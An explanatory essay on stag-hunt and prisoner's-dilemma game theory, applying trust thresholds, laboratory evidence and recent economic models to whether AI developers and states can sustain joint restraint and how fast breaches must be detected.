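# Assurance, verification and conditional commitments as remedies for stag-hunt structures in AI development

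## What is a stag hunt, and how does it differ from a prisoner's dilemma?

A stag hunt, or assurance game, is a situation in which each party does best to cooperate if it expects the others to cooperate, and to defect if it expects them to defect. Game theorists usually compare it with the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best to defect whatever the others do, although everyone would gain if all cooperated. The two games look alike from outside because both can end in an outcome that nobody wanted, but they call for different remedies.

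The difference matters for artificial intelligence (AI), where a small number of companies and governments compete to build the most capable systems. Some proposals for limiting the dangers of that race depend on joint restraint, meaning a slowdown, cap or pause that all the relevant developers or states observe. If the race is a stag hunt, joint restraint can hold without an enforcer, as long as each party has good reason to expect the others to comply. In a prisoner's dilemma, each party would break the agreement even if it fully trusted the others to keep it.

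### Rousseau's hunters

The stag hunt takes its name from a passage in Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Early humans are hunting a deer together, and each knows that he must keep to his post. When a hare runs past one of them, he chases it. The John Templeton Foundation's *All the World's a Stag* quotes Rousseau as saying that this hunter "would have cared very little" that his companions lost their prey.

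Rousseau did not say how much a hare is worth, or how likely the hunt is to succeed if everyone stays put. The philosopher Brian Skyrms specified both in *The Stag Hunt* (2001). In his version, a hunter can always catch a hare alone, and it is worth 3. Two hunters who both stay with the stag get 4 each, and one who stays while the other leaves gets nothing. Both prefer the stag, but a hunter who thinks the other is as likely to leave as to stay expects only 2 from it, so he goes after the hare for a certain 3. Skyrms writes that rational hunters can still end up with the stag, but "they need a measure of trust" to get there.

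### Four payoffs and a trust threshold

Four letters describe the general case. R is what a player gets when both cooperate, T what it gets by defecting while the other cooperates, P what it gets when both defect, and S what it gets by cooperating alone. In both games R is larger than P, and P is larger than S. The whole difference lies between R and T: with R above T the game is a stag hunt, and with T above R it is a prisoner's dilemma. These numbers make a stag hunt:

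| Own choice | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 10 | S = 1 |
| Defect | T = 8 | P = 5 |

A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which everyone is playing a best response to everyone else. If the other player cooperates, cooperating yields 10 and defecting yields 8. If the other player defects, cooperating yields 1 and defecting yields 5. So the game has two stable equilibria, joint cooperation and joint defection, because a player who switches alone from either one gets less.

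If T rises from 8 to 12, defecting becomes the better reply to a cooperator (12 against 10) and remains the better reply to a defector. Joint defection is then the only equilibrium, and each player gets 5 instead of the 10 they would get from joint cooperation.

In the stag hunt, everything turns on how likely the other player is to cooperate. Call that probability p. Cooperating yields pR + (1 − p)S on average, and defecting yields pT + (1 − p)P. Cooperating does at least as well when p(R − T) ≥ (1 − p)(P − S). In words, the advantage of cooperating with a cooperator, weighted by its chance, has to cover the loss from cooperating with a defector. Solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the other side's cooperation at which cooperating is worth the risk:

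p* = (P − S) / ((P − S) + (R − T))

With the numbers in the table, this is 4/(4 + 2), or 2/3. At that probability, both choices have an expected payoff of 7. With T at 12, the formula gives 4/(4 − 2), or 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so cooperating isn't worthwhile even if the other is certain to cooperate.

The payoff for cooperating alone can greatly change the threshold, which is how likely the other player must be to cooperate before cooperating is the better choice. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) compares two stag hunts that differ only in this payoff. In both, a player gets 1 from joint cooperation, 0 from joint defection, and −1 from defecting against a cooperator. The threshold is about 33% if a lone cooperator loses 1 and about 98% if a lone cooperator loses 100. Players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection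 in both games, but hardly anyone would risk losing 100 on a stranger's word.

The economist Amartya Sen gave the stag hunt its other name, the assurance game. His 1967 article on how much a society should save for later generations distinguished cases in which people must be compelled to contribute from cases in which they need only be assured that others will. The political scientist Robert Jervis applied the stag hunt to international relations in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978). In a security dilemma, one state arms for its own safety, its neighbours feel less safe and arm as well, and all of them end up poorer and no safer. Jervis emphasised S, the payoff from cooperating when the other side defects. A state that a single betrayal could destroy will not disarm, even if it would prefer a world in which everybody did. Skyrms later used the stag hunt as a model of the social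 contract, in which both the status quo and the reform are equilibria and those who move towards the reform bear the risk.

### Why the safe outcome can win

Players in a stag hunt may not cooperate, even though they all prefer joint cooperation. In *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988), John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten described two criteria that can favor different equilibria. An equilibrium is payoff dominant if it gives every player more than the alternative does. It is risk dominant if playing it is the best response to believing that the other player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. Joint cooperation is therefore risk dominant when the trust threshold is below one half, and joint defection is risk dominant when the threshold is above it. In the example with a threshold of 2/3, cooperation is payoff dominant but defection is risk dominant.

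*Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) illustrates the tension with a bet. A person wins $10,000 if a stranger accepts the same bet, and loses $90,000 if the stranger declines. Both would be better off if both accepted, but accepting makes sense only for someone at least 90% sure that the stranger will accept too. Van Damme and Carlsson believe that many people would hesitate even after a chance to talk.

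The theorists never settled whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should prevail. Harsanyi and Selten put payoff dominance first, though they knew the justification was questionable. In 1995, Harsanyi changed his mind and proposed using risk dominance alone. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, attributes the change to an argument by Robert Aumann about the worth of promises.

More players make the problem harder. David Hume observed in the eighteenth century that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each sees that the project will fail if he doesn't do his part, but that a thousand people cannot. Suppose a player has five rivals, cooperation fails unless all five take part, and each does so independently with probability 0.9. The chance that all five cooperate is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. With a threshold of 2/3, the player should defect, even though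 each rival is very likely to cooperate. With three rivals, the chance would be about 0.73, and cooperating would be worth the risk. With five, each rival would have to be about 92% likely to cooperate for the chance to reach the threshold.

The 0.59 chance of success assumes that the rivals choose independently and that a single defection ruins the venture. If the rivals all respond to the same evidence, their choices move together, and the probability that all of them cooperate can come close to the probability that a given rival does. If the venture can survive one defector, the chance of success rises to 0.92.

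Van Damme and Carlsson calculated how group size affects risk dominance when the hunt succeeds only if everyone joins. With two players, the safe choice is risk dominant once it pays more than half of the joint prize. By their formula, this threshold drops to about a quarter of the prize in a group of six and approaches zero as the group grows. A rival rule from the economist Werner Güth gives the same answer for any number of players, but van Damme and Carlsson find this counterintuitive, and the laboratory evidence supports them.

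### What people do in the laboratory

*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reports the classic experiment on group size. Students in groups of 14 to 16 each chose an effort level from 1 to 7 without talking. Effort cost money, and everyone's earnings rose with the lowest effort in the group. If all chose 7, each earned $1.30 for the round, and if all chose 1, each earned $0.70. A student who chose 7 while anyone else chose 1 earned $0.10. After each round the experimenters announced the lowest choice, and the group played again.

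Choices varied widely at the start and then fell. Crawford (1991), in *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, reports that 72% of the students had reached the lowest level within ten rounds. Confusion does not explain the fall, because when the experimenters made effort free, so that choosing 7 carried no risk, 84% of the students chose it at once and 96% had done so by the fifth round. When the experimenters restored the cost, choices fell again, and faster, with 84% of the students at the lowest level within five rounds. Presumably the students had learned little from the free rounds about what the others would do once effort had a cost.

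Pairs behaved differently under the same payoffs. Among students who kept the same partner, 90% reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When partners changed every round, choices showed no clear trend. The threshold helps to explain the contrast between large groups and pairs. Considering only the choices 7 and 1, the threshold in this game is a one-half chance that everyone else chooses 7. In a pair, only one partner has to be that reliable, but in a group of sixteen, each of the fifteen others has to be about 95% reliable.

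Players tend to choose the risk-dominant action, but not always. Dal Bó and colleagues pooled eight earlier experiments on two-player stag hunts, with 970 subjects and no communication, and found groups that reached perfect cooperation although defection was risk dominant. In their new experiment, students played sixteen stag hunts with different payoffs side by side. By the last round, 97% of them cooperated in the game with the lowest threshold (0.24) and 9% in the game with the highest (0.91). At thresholds in between, much depended on the group. In one game with a threshold of 0.43, cooperation rose above 90% in one session and fell below 20% in another. Since the payoffs were identical, the difference must come from the people and what they came to expect of each other.

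### Promises, and Aumann's objection

If expectations matter this much, an obvious remedy is to let the players talk. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) tested this in *Communication in Coordination Games*. In their game, defecting yielded 800 points whatever the other player did, joint cooperation yielded 1,000 each, and a lone cooperator got nothing. Cooperating therefore had the higher expected score only if the other player's probability of cooperating was above 0.8. Before choosing, one player or both could make a non-binding announcement of their choice. Charness reports that in the last eleven rounds, pairs reached joint cooperation 0% of the time without messages, 53% when one player could send a message, and 90% when both could.

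In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), Robert Aumann had already objected to such promises. In his game, each player gets 9 if both cooperate and 7 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 8 and the cooperator gets 0. A player who plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, because that raises the defector's payoff from 7 to 8. A player will therefore say "I will cooperate" whether or not it plans to, so the promise carries no information. The game that Cooper and colleagues used does not test this, since a defector there gets 800 whatever the other player does and gains nothing by lying.

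Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted the logic but doubted the conclusion. In a stag hunt, a player who expects the other to believe the promise does best to keep it. Charness tested this in Barcelona, using payoffs like Aumann's and having one player state an intention on a written slip. Joint cooperation was 86% with the slips and 16% without them. Charness then used the same kind of slip in a prisoner's dilemma, where 79% of the senders promised to cooperate, about one in ten of those kept the promise, and joint cooperation was 2%. When senders in the stag hunt had to fix their action before writing the message, joint cooperation was only 38%, and some groups nearly always cooperated while others nearly always defected.

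Other experiments are less encouraging. Ellingsen and Östling, in *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?*, review one by Clark, Kay and Sefton in which messages from both players raised joint cooperation from 2% to 70% in the game of Cooper and colleagues. In a more standard stag hunt, joint cooperation with such messages was only 19%. Burton, Loomes and Sefton found that messages from both players did worse than messages from one, at 34% against 52%. Aumann seems to be right about the logic but too pessimistic about pairs of students playing for small sums. It is doubtful that words alone would help as much at high stakes, though his objection does not apply in the same way to signals that are hard to fake. For large groups, Ellingsen and Östling quote a survey by Camerer and Weber, who concluded that all players must send messages publicly.

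### What each game needs

In a stag hunt, assurance is enough to bring about cooperation. Assurance is anything that gives a party good reason to expect the others to cooperate, and it works by raising each party's estimate of that chance above the threshold. Penalties for defection are unnecessary because a party that trusts the others already prefers to cooperate. In a prisoner's dilemma, defection has the higher payoff even when the other side is certain to cooperate, so someone has to change the payoffs. In the example with T at 12, a penalty of 4 for defecting against a cooperator would reduce T to 8 and turn the game into the stag hunt in the table.

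Someone has to set up penalties, and groups find that hard as well. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) let groups in the laboratory create institutions for sanctions or enforced commitments, and found that groups of eight or twelve, unlike groups of four, almost never succeeded.

Repetition can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt without any institution to change the payoffs. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, T = 4, P = 2 and S = 1, and supposes that after each round there is a 60% chance of another. The players either always defect, or cooperate until the other defects and then retaliate. Over the whole series, the expected payoffs are R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4, which make the game a stag hunt. If the chance of another round is below one half, it remains a prisoner's dilemma. The trust threshold of the new game is 2/3, so a player who thinks the other is less likely than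 that to start by cooperating still does better to defect, and needs assurance before cooperating.

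## When does a race to build advanced AI have the payoffs of a stag hunt?

A race to build advanced AI is a stag hunt if each developer would hold back when it expects its rivals to hold back, and would race when it expects them to race. Few people dispute the second condition. The disagreement is over whether a developer would hold back if its rivals did, or use the opening to pull ahead. That depends on how dangerous it is to race alone and how much a lone racer would gain if nothing went wrong.

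### An example with two developers

Suppose two developers (companies or states) compete for benefits worth 1 in total. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing. The numbers in this example are illustrative.

If both developers hold back, each gets half of the benefits, and the probability of catastrophe is q_c. If one races alone, it takes a share s and the other gets 1 − s, with a probability q_d that a catastrophe wipes out both shares. If both race, each expects half, and the probability of catastrophe is q_r. In the notation of the previous section, the payoffs are:

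- joint restraint: R = (1 − q_c)/2
- racing alone: T = s(1 − q_d)
- a joint race: P = (1 − q_r)/2
- holding back alone: S = (1 − s)(1 − q_d)

Restraint is the best response to restraint when R is at least T, that is, when (1 − q_c)/2 ≥ s(1 − q_d).

Let s be 0.7, q_c 0.05 and q_r 0.5. If racing alone carries a 40% risk of catastrophe, R is 0.475 and T is 0.42, so a developer that trusts its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too. P is 0.25 and S is 0.18, which makes the game a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 0.56. At a 20% risk, T rises to 0.56 and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. The game changes type at a risk of about 32%. The table starts from the 40% case and changes one number at a time.

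| Case | R | T | P | S | Game | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 0.475 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | Stag hunt | 0.56 |
| Racing alone is safer (q_d = 0.2) | 0.475 | 0.56 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| A lead is more decisive (s = 0.9) | 0.475 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.06 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |
| A lead is less decisive (s = 0.6) | 0.475 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.24 | Stag hunt | 0.08 |
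| Restraint lowers the risk less (q_c = 0.2) | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.18 | Prisoner's dilemma | None |

A decisive lead makes cooperation harder because it increases both the gain from racing alone and the loss from being left behind. If a lone racer takes 60% of the benefits, each developer needs to be only 8% sure that the other will cooperate for cooperation to be its better choice. If a lone racer takes 90%, racing is the better choice even for a developer that is certain the other will cooperate.

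The last row concerns how developers use the time that restraint gives them. If safety research during a slowdown reduces the risk to 5%, waiting is worth a lot. If it reduces the risk only to 20%, a developer does better by racing alone, with a 40% risk, for the larger share. With the other numbers unchanged, restraint has to reduce the risk to 16% or less for the game to be a stag hunt.

The condition does not depend on q_r, the risk of a joint race. The usual warnings about how badly things would go if everyone raced show only that joint restraint beats a joint race, which is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. Within a stag hunt, a more dangerous joint race does help, because it makes racing a worse response when the other side races. Raising q_r from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the threshold in the first row from 0.56 to 0.27. But where racing alone carries a 20% risk, the same change produces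 a game of chicken, in which each side does best by doing the opposite of the other and would prefer to be the one that races.

All of these probabilities are developers' beliefs. A developer that puts the risk of racing alone at 40% will respond to a trustworthy rival differently from one that puts it at 20%, whatever the true risk is.

### Is a catastrophe worse than losing?

If the winner takes everything (s = 1) and joint restraint is perfectly safe (q_c = 0), the condition for a stag hunt becomes q_d ≥ 1/2. Opponents of an AI treaty have arrived at the same figure. The commentator Hunter Ash argued in 2026 that deterrence cannot work for AI as it does for nuclear weapons, because building a superintelligence (an AI that greatly exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) and using it are the same act. He argued that a country that held back while its rival secretly built one would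 have nothing to retaliate with, so holding back makes sense only if the probability of catastrophe is well above 50%.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the 50% figure is right only if a catastrophe is no worse than losing the race. The two-developer example also assumes this, since a developer gets zero whether it loses the winner-take-all race or suffers a catastrophe. In the post's model, both sides get 0 if neither builds, winning is worth W, losing is worth −W, and a catastrophe is worth −|D|. If q is the probability that the winner loses control of its AI, a lone builder's expected payoff is (1 − q)W − q|D|. This is negative, and the game is a stag hunt, when q exceeds W/(W + |D|). That threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as losing, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. The post describes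 a factor of nine as fairly conservative, given that a catastrophe here means the complete loss of human control over the future and probably extinction.

The logic is right, but the crossover is a weak standard. Exactly at the crossover, the trust threshold is 1, so any doubt about the other side is a reason to build. In this model the threshold is (1 − q)W/(q|D|). If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, each side must be 63% sure that the other won't build when the risk is 15%, and 44% sure when it is 20%. The post also points out that the crossover does not depend on how bad it is to lose, so Ash's fear of losing can never turn the stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. That is true, but fear of losing still raises the trust threshold. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the threshold at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%.

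One commenter on the post objected that victory might be as good as extinction would be bad, since the winner could use the resources of the whole reachable universe for its own purposes. The commenter doubted that politicians reason this way, but thought they might be moved by the prospect that a leader who would otherwise age and die could perhaps live almost indefinitely if superintelligence came soon. This seems to be the best reply to the post, because it challenges the assumption that nothing is lost by waiting. The post's author replied that most decision-makers in government do not think about life extension, though the heads of AI companies very well might.

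The same commenter suggested that a rival's victory might be tolerable if the rival shares many of one's values, which would lower the threshold and make restraint less risky. But the author conceded that if the gain from winning exceeds the loss from losing, and the risk of catastrophe is very low, both sides prefer a joint race to a joint pause, so there is no dilemma.

The value placed on catastrophe also explains why assurance could achieve so little in the earliest models. In the foundational one, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), teams decide once how much safety to sacrifice for speed, and competition pushes them to sacrifice more. Knowing more about a rival's progress can increase the danger, presumably because a team that knows it is slightly behind has the most to gain from cutting corners. That is a reason for caution about transparency as a remedy,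 although the result concerns information about capabilities, not about whether a rival is keeping a promise.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) changes two features of that model. It allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of a safe victory, and it replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between pausing and racing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. The new model's other inputs are the gap in capability between two states, the size of the winner's advantage, and the uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

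The result is four "worlds". In one, each state pauses whatever the other does. In another, both race. In a third, which Roussel and colleagues call Trust, both prefer a joint pause but fear that the other will race, so the game is a stag hunt. In the fourth, the leading state pauses and the lagging state races to overtake it.

In the paper's model, two equally capable states are in a winner-take-all race with little uncertainty. Racing is the only equilibrium if the loss from a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times the value of a safe victory. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, the game is a stag hunt. Above 8.9 times, each state pauses even if the other races. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the game is a stag hunt between 0.8 and 5.9 times.

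A large capability gap removes the stag hunt. If the leading state has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, then for costs between about 1.4 and 3.6 the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard races. Assurance doesn't help in this range, because the laggard already knows that the leader will pause.

Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium on superintelligence can be in a state's self-interest. Two of them work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Their model also favors restraint by assuming that a joint pause eliminates the risk completely and that one of the states still goes on to win safely. In the two-developer example, this means q_c is zero. If a pause left some risk, a catastrophe would have to be even worse for the game to be a stag hunt.

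### What is a lead worth?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, models a race that is a prisoner's dilemma only some of the time. The model isolates the value of finishing first. Two countries choose between baseline and accelerated development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. One of the two is certain to develop it. The first to do so gets A and the other gets B. If only one country accelerates, the other still has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c when AGI arrives.

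A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, there are two equilibria, one where both countries accelerate and one where neither does, and both countries prefer the second.

Suppose that being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20, and a country that holds back alone has a 25% chance of being first. Accelerating alone then gains 20. Both countries accelerate if the cost is 15, but the game is a stag hunt if the cost is 40. The trust threshold is the gain divided by the cost, so it is 0.5 when the cost is 40 and 0.8 when the cost is 25.

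The model relies heavily on the assumption that both countries face the full danger as soon as one of them accelerates, and that the second adds nothing to it by accelerating too. A country with an accelerating rival therefore has no safety reason to hold back, and always accelerates. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the game would change if two racers created more danger than one, as they do in the two-developer example.

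In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence is a "trust dilemma", another name for a stag hunt. They start from two assumptions held by advocates of an American race, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed and rational. They argue that these assumptions make a race extremely dangerous for three reasons. A nuclear power that expected a rival to neutralise its deterrent would have reason to attack first, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons. A system able to overpower the world's militaries would be a mortal danger if its developers lost control of it. The few people in charge of the system could also use it to overthrow their own government.

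Katzke and Futerman's argument depends on assuming defensive realism, a theory in international relations which holds that states seek security above all, not dominance. If a rival is not building a superintelligence, a purely defensive state is already safe from one, so it has little to gain from building its own. Even a small risk of war or loss of control then makes restraint the best response to restraint. A government that also wants wealth or supremacy might judge differently. Katzke and Futerman themselves quote a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

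In their numerical example of a stag hunt, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as disastrous as losing control. So it builds, although it would prefer that nobody did. It would hold back only if it were more than 90% sure that China would too.

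Katzke and Futerman argue that states need less trust to hold back as the difference in payoff between joint restraint and a joint race grows, so verification "could be far from perfect". This is too optimistic as a general claim, because the trust required also depends on what happens to a state that holds back alone. That outcome is terrible if its rival gains a decisive military advantage. The prospect of such an advantage, which makes racing so dangerous, therefore also raises the level of trust that restraint requires.

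In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, Dasdan (2025) assumes that the gain from a lead is enormous and compares AI developers with firms that keep working hours long for fear of losing business to one another. Dasdan shows with computer-checked proofs that if racing is better for every party whatever the others do, the only equilibrium is a universal race. Dasdan calls this outcome a tragedy if everyone would also prefer universal restraint to a universal race.

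Whether the theorem applies to AI depends on its first premise, which Dasdan supports only with an informal argument. The argument is that a developer may capture the whole market if it accelerates while its competitors hold back, and may not survive if it holds back while they accelerate. Dasdan notes that the premise has not been established in general, and that if no party gains by racing alone, the problem is "one of assurance".

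The argument also contains a tension. Dasdan argues that even a likely winner should prefer universal restraint because the danger of a catastrophe could make the value of winning negative, no one knows who will win, and leads may not last. But rapid imitation also makes a lead less valuable to a lone racer, and so does the danger of catastrophe, unless racing alone is much safer than racing against others. It could be, because a developer with no one close behind has more time for testing. In the two-developer example, a 20% risk for a lone racer and a 50% risk in a joint race satisfy both of Dasdan's premises. But someone who believes that the main danger is the technology itself, rather than the rush to build it, should expect the two risks to be similar, which makes the game more likely to be a stag hunt.

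Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield had approached the question by looking for remedies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). Without a formal model, they named five factors that make companies more likely to cooperate on safety, and these match the terms of the trust calculation. The factors are greater confidence that others will cooperate, a larger benefit from joint cooperation, a smaller loss from cooperating alone, a smaller gain from exploiting a cooperator, and greater shared harm if nobody cooperates.

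### Does a lone racer stay alone?

In the models discussed so far, each side chooses once. Real developers can watch each other and respond, which makes breaking away less valuable.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race with many rounds, in which both countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress until AGI arrives. If accelerating alone gains 20 and costs 15, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma when they choose only once. But if they must stick to one strategy until AGI arrives, restraint can still be an equilibrium, provided that its interim returns are sufficiently higher than those from accelerating alone. The difference must be about 0.6 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and 5 if the chance is 50%. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain when both sides think that AGI is close, unless the cost of acceleration already outweighs the gain.

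If the countries can respond to each other, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. This threat can sustain restraint if AGI is distant enough and joint restraint brings higher interim returns than joint acceleration. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND paper, adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

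*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives the most detailed treatment of a race in which firms can respond to each other. Two firms that care only about profit choose at every moment how fast to develop, from not at all to full speed. Safety research advances at a fixed rate g, where full speed is 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays within what safety research can handle. Once it goes beyond that point, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen at any time, and the risk does not fall as the firm gets further ahead of safety research. The alternative to racing is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. In this model, firms that pace advance only as fast as safety research does.

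A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing just as valuable as it is under the actual, changing risk. Two cutoffs then determine the outcome:

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain pacing, and racing is an equilibrium.
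- Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

The cutoffs differ because a firm loses less by slowing down with its rival than by slowing down alone. A firm that slows alone gives up all the profit that its own progress would have brought, but if its rival slows too, it avoids the harm that the rival's progress would have done. A risk can be high enough to justify a joint slowdown but too low to justify a unilateral one, and in that range each firm needs assurance that the other will slow down.

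With α = 2, β = 1 and safety research at half of full speed, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case in which the effective hazard is 0.9 and one firm has a small lead. The leader's payoff is 0.3448 if it races from the start, and 0.3396 if it slows down until a rival that never slows has caught up and then races again. A profit-maximising firm therefore races, although the difference is only about 1.5% and both firms would do better if they paced together.

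Faster safety research makes pacing easier to sustain because firms give up less growth by keeping to its speed. But they still need to trust each other, because when risk rises in proportion to a firm's lead over safety research, racing can remain an equilibrium even if that research moves almost as fast as a firm at full speed.

These firms can hold back even if they care nothing for humanity and no government punishes them for racing, because each sees the other's progress at once. A firm that breaks away soon faces a racing rival, so it has to choose between pacing together and racing together, much as repetition turned a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt in Skyrms's example. If firms can hide their internal progress for a time, a defector can build a lead before its rival responds, and pacing becomes harder to sustain. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a similar objection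 to an AI treaty, made in 2024 by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He argued that in a tight race it would be too easy to break out of an agreement and reach superintelligence first, and that a state that fell months behind might never catch up.

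## How quickly must a breach be detected for joint restraint to hold?

The answer depends on what the other parties have to find out. A developer that has stopped wants its rivals to know, because they may then stop too, while one that has secretly broken an agreement wants to hide it. In both cases there is a detection lag, the time between a party's action and the others learning of it. A breach also starts a response window, the time left to respond to a secret advance before it becomes decisive, and the others must discover the breach before that window closes.

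Two economic models quantify these delays. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) consider firms that want their rivals to see them stop. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) considers states that each have something to gain by cheating.

### Two firms that stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* appeared shortly before the same economists' paper on pacing and models a simpler race. Two firms advance at the same constant speed until each decides to stop, and a firm that has stopped can't restart. As in the later paper, each firm's profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. Here the hazard, or rate of disaster, depends on how advanced the leading technology is and lasts until both firms have stopped. Each firm then keeps earning from what it has built.

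Suppose first that each firm immediately sees when the other stops. Once its rival has stopped, a firm that continues for another moment raises all its future profits by some percentage but also exposes them all to the hazard. It stops when the hazard rate is at least as high as the rate at which its own progress raises its profits.

Now suppose both firms are still advancing when they reach that point. If one stops, the other sees it and stops too, because it has no reason to go on alone. Either firm can therefore end the race by stopping. It prefers to stop because carrying on is no longer worth the risk, even in the best case, where the rival stands still while the firm pulls ahead. So in every equilibrium the race ends at or before this point, but never before the point at which a monopolist would stop. The upper limit also holds for more than two firms. Each firm that stops knows that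 the remaining ones will see it, and the same reasoning applies to them until the last one stops.

### Why delay makes each firm want to be second

Slow detection undermines joint restraint. A firm that stops must wait for its rival to notice. Meanwhile, the rival's progress reduces the first firm's profits, and the disaster can still happen.

Fudenberg and Koh work through an example with a discount rate r of 0.1 and a constant hazard λ of 1. A firm's own progress raises its profits at rate α = 0.5, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β = 0.25. The hazard is already twice α, so with instant news both firms would stop immediately. Per unit of current profit, the possible outcomes are worth:

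- both firms stop now: 1/r = 10
- both race forever: 1/(r + λ − α + β) = 1/0.85, or about 1.18
- one stops and the other never notices: 1/(r + λ + β) = 1/1.35, or about 0.74

Let ω be the rate at which a firm detects that its rival has stopped, so that the mean detection lag is 1/ω. Stopping first is worth 0.74 + 9.26 × ω/(ω + 1.35). The 9.26 is the difference in value between a joint stop and an unnoticed one, and the fraction reduces it to account for the wait. Stopping first is worth the same as an endless race, 1.18, when ω is 1/15, or a mean lag of 15 time units.

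If news takes longer than that to arrive on average, endless racing is an equilibrium, and it certainly ends in disaster. Joint stopping is also an equilibrium, so slow detection makes disaster possible but not inevitable. If news arrives faster, both firms eventually stop in every equilibrium.

A lag of 15 is long. With a hazard of 1, disaster arrives after one time unit of racing on average, so a rival that takes 15 units to notice has only a one in sixteen chance of noticing in time. This is enough because joint stopping is worth more than eight times as much as an endless race. Other values require much faster detection. If the discount rate is 0.5 and the hazard 0.6, racing forever and stopping unnoticed keep their earlier values, but joint stopping is worth only 2. The critical lag is then 1.4 time units, and the rival must have a better than even chance of noticing before disaster.

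In general, the critical detection rate is rα/(λ − α + β). A higher hazard lowers this rate, so joint restraint can hold with slower detection when the technology is more dangerous. This is because the extra danger hurts a firm in an endless race more than a firm that only has to survive until its rival notices the breach.

Even when detection is fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would rather the other stopped first. The table uses the original example, and its last column gives the value for a firm that keeps racing until it sees that its rival has stopped.

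| Mean detection lag | Stopping first | Stopping after the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 1.18 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 3.24 | 5.45 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

The result is a war of attrition, in which both firms want the race to end but each waits for the other to stop first. Fast detection keeps this war short because, as the detection lag approaches zero, the advantage of stopping second vanishes, while each unit of time spent racing harms both firms about as much as before. Fudenberg and Koh show that when detection is fast enough, the firms overshoot the point where they would have stopped under instant detection by an amount that shrinks in proportion to the lag.

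If each firm were sure the other would keep to an agreed date, both could stop then without waiting for confirmation. Stopping together is worth 10, more than a firm can get by waiting at any lag in the table.

### When the rival might never stop

Firms are rarely that sure, so Fudenberg and Koh suppose that each firm has some chance of being a type that never stops, whatever it learns. Let p be the probability that the rival is an ordinary firm, one that will stop under the right conditions.

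In the original example, with a mean lag of 2, a firm that stops on the agreed date gets 10 if the rival is ordinary and 0.74 if the rival never stops. A firm that races on until it has confirmation gets 5.45 and 1.18 respectively. Stopping on the date therefore gains 4.55 if the rival is ordinary and loses 0.44 if it never stops, so it is worthwhile if p, the probability that the rival is ordinary, is at least 8.7%.

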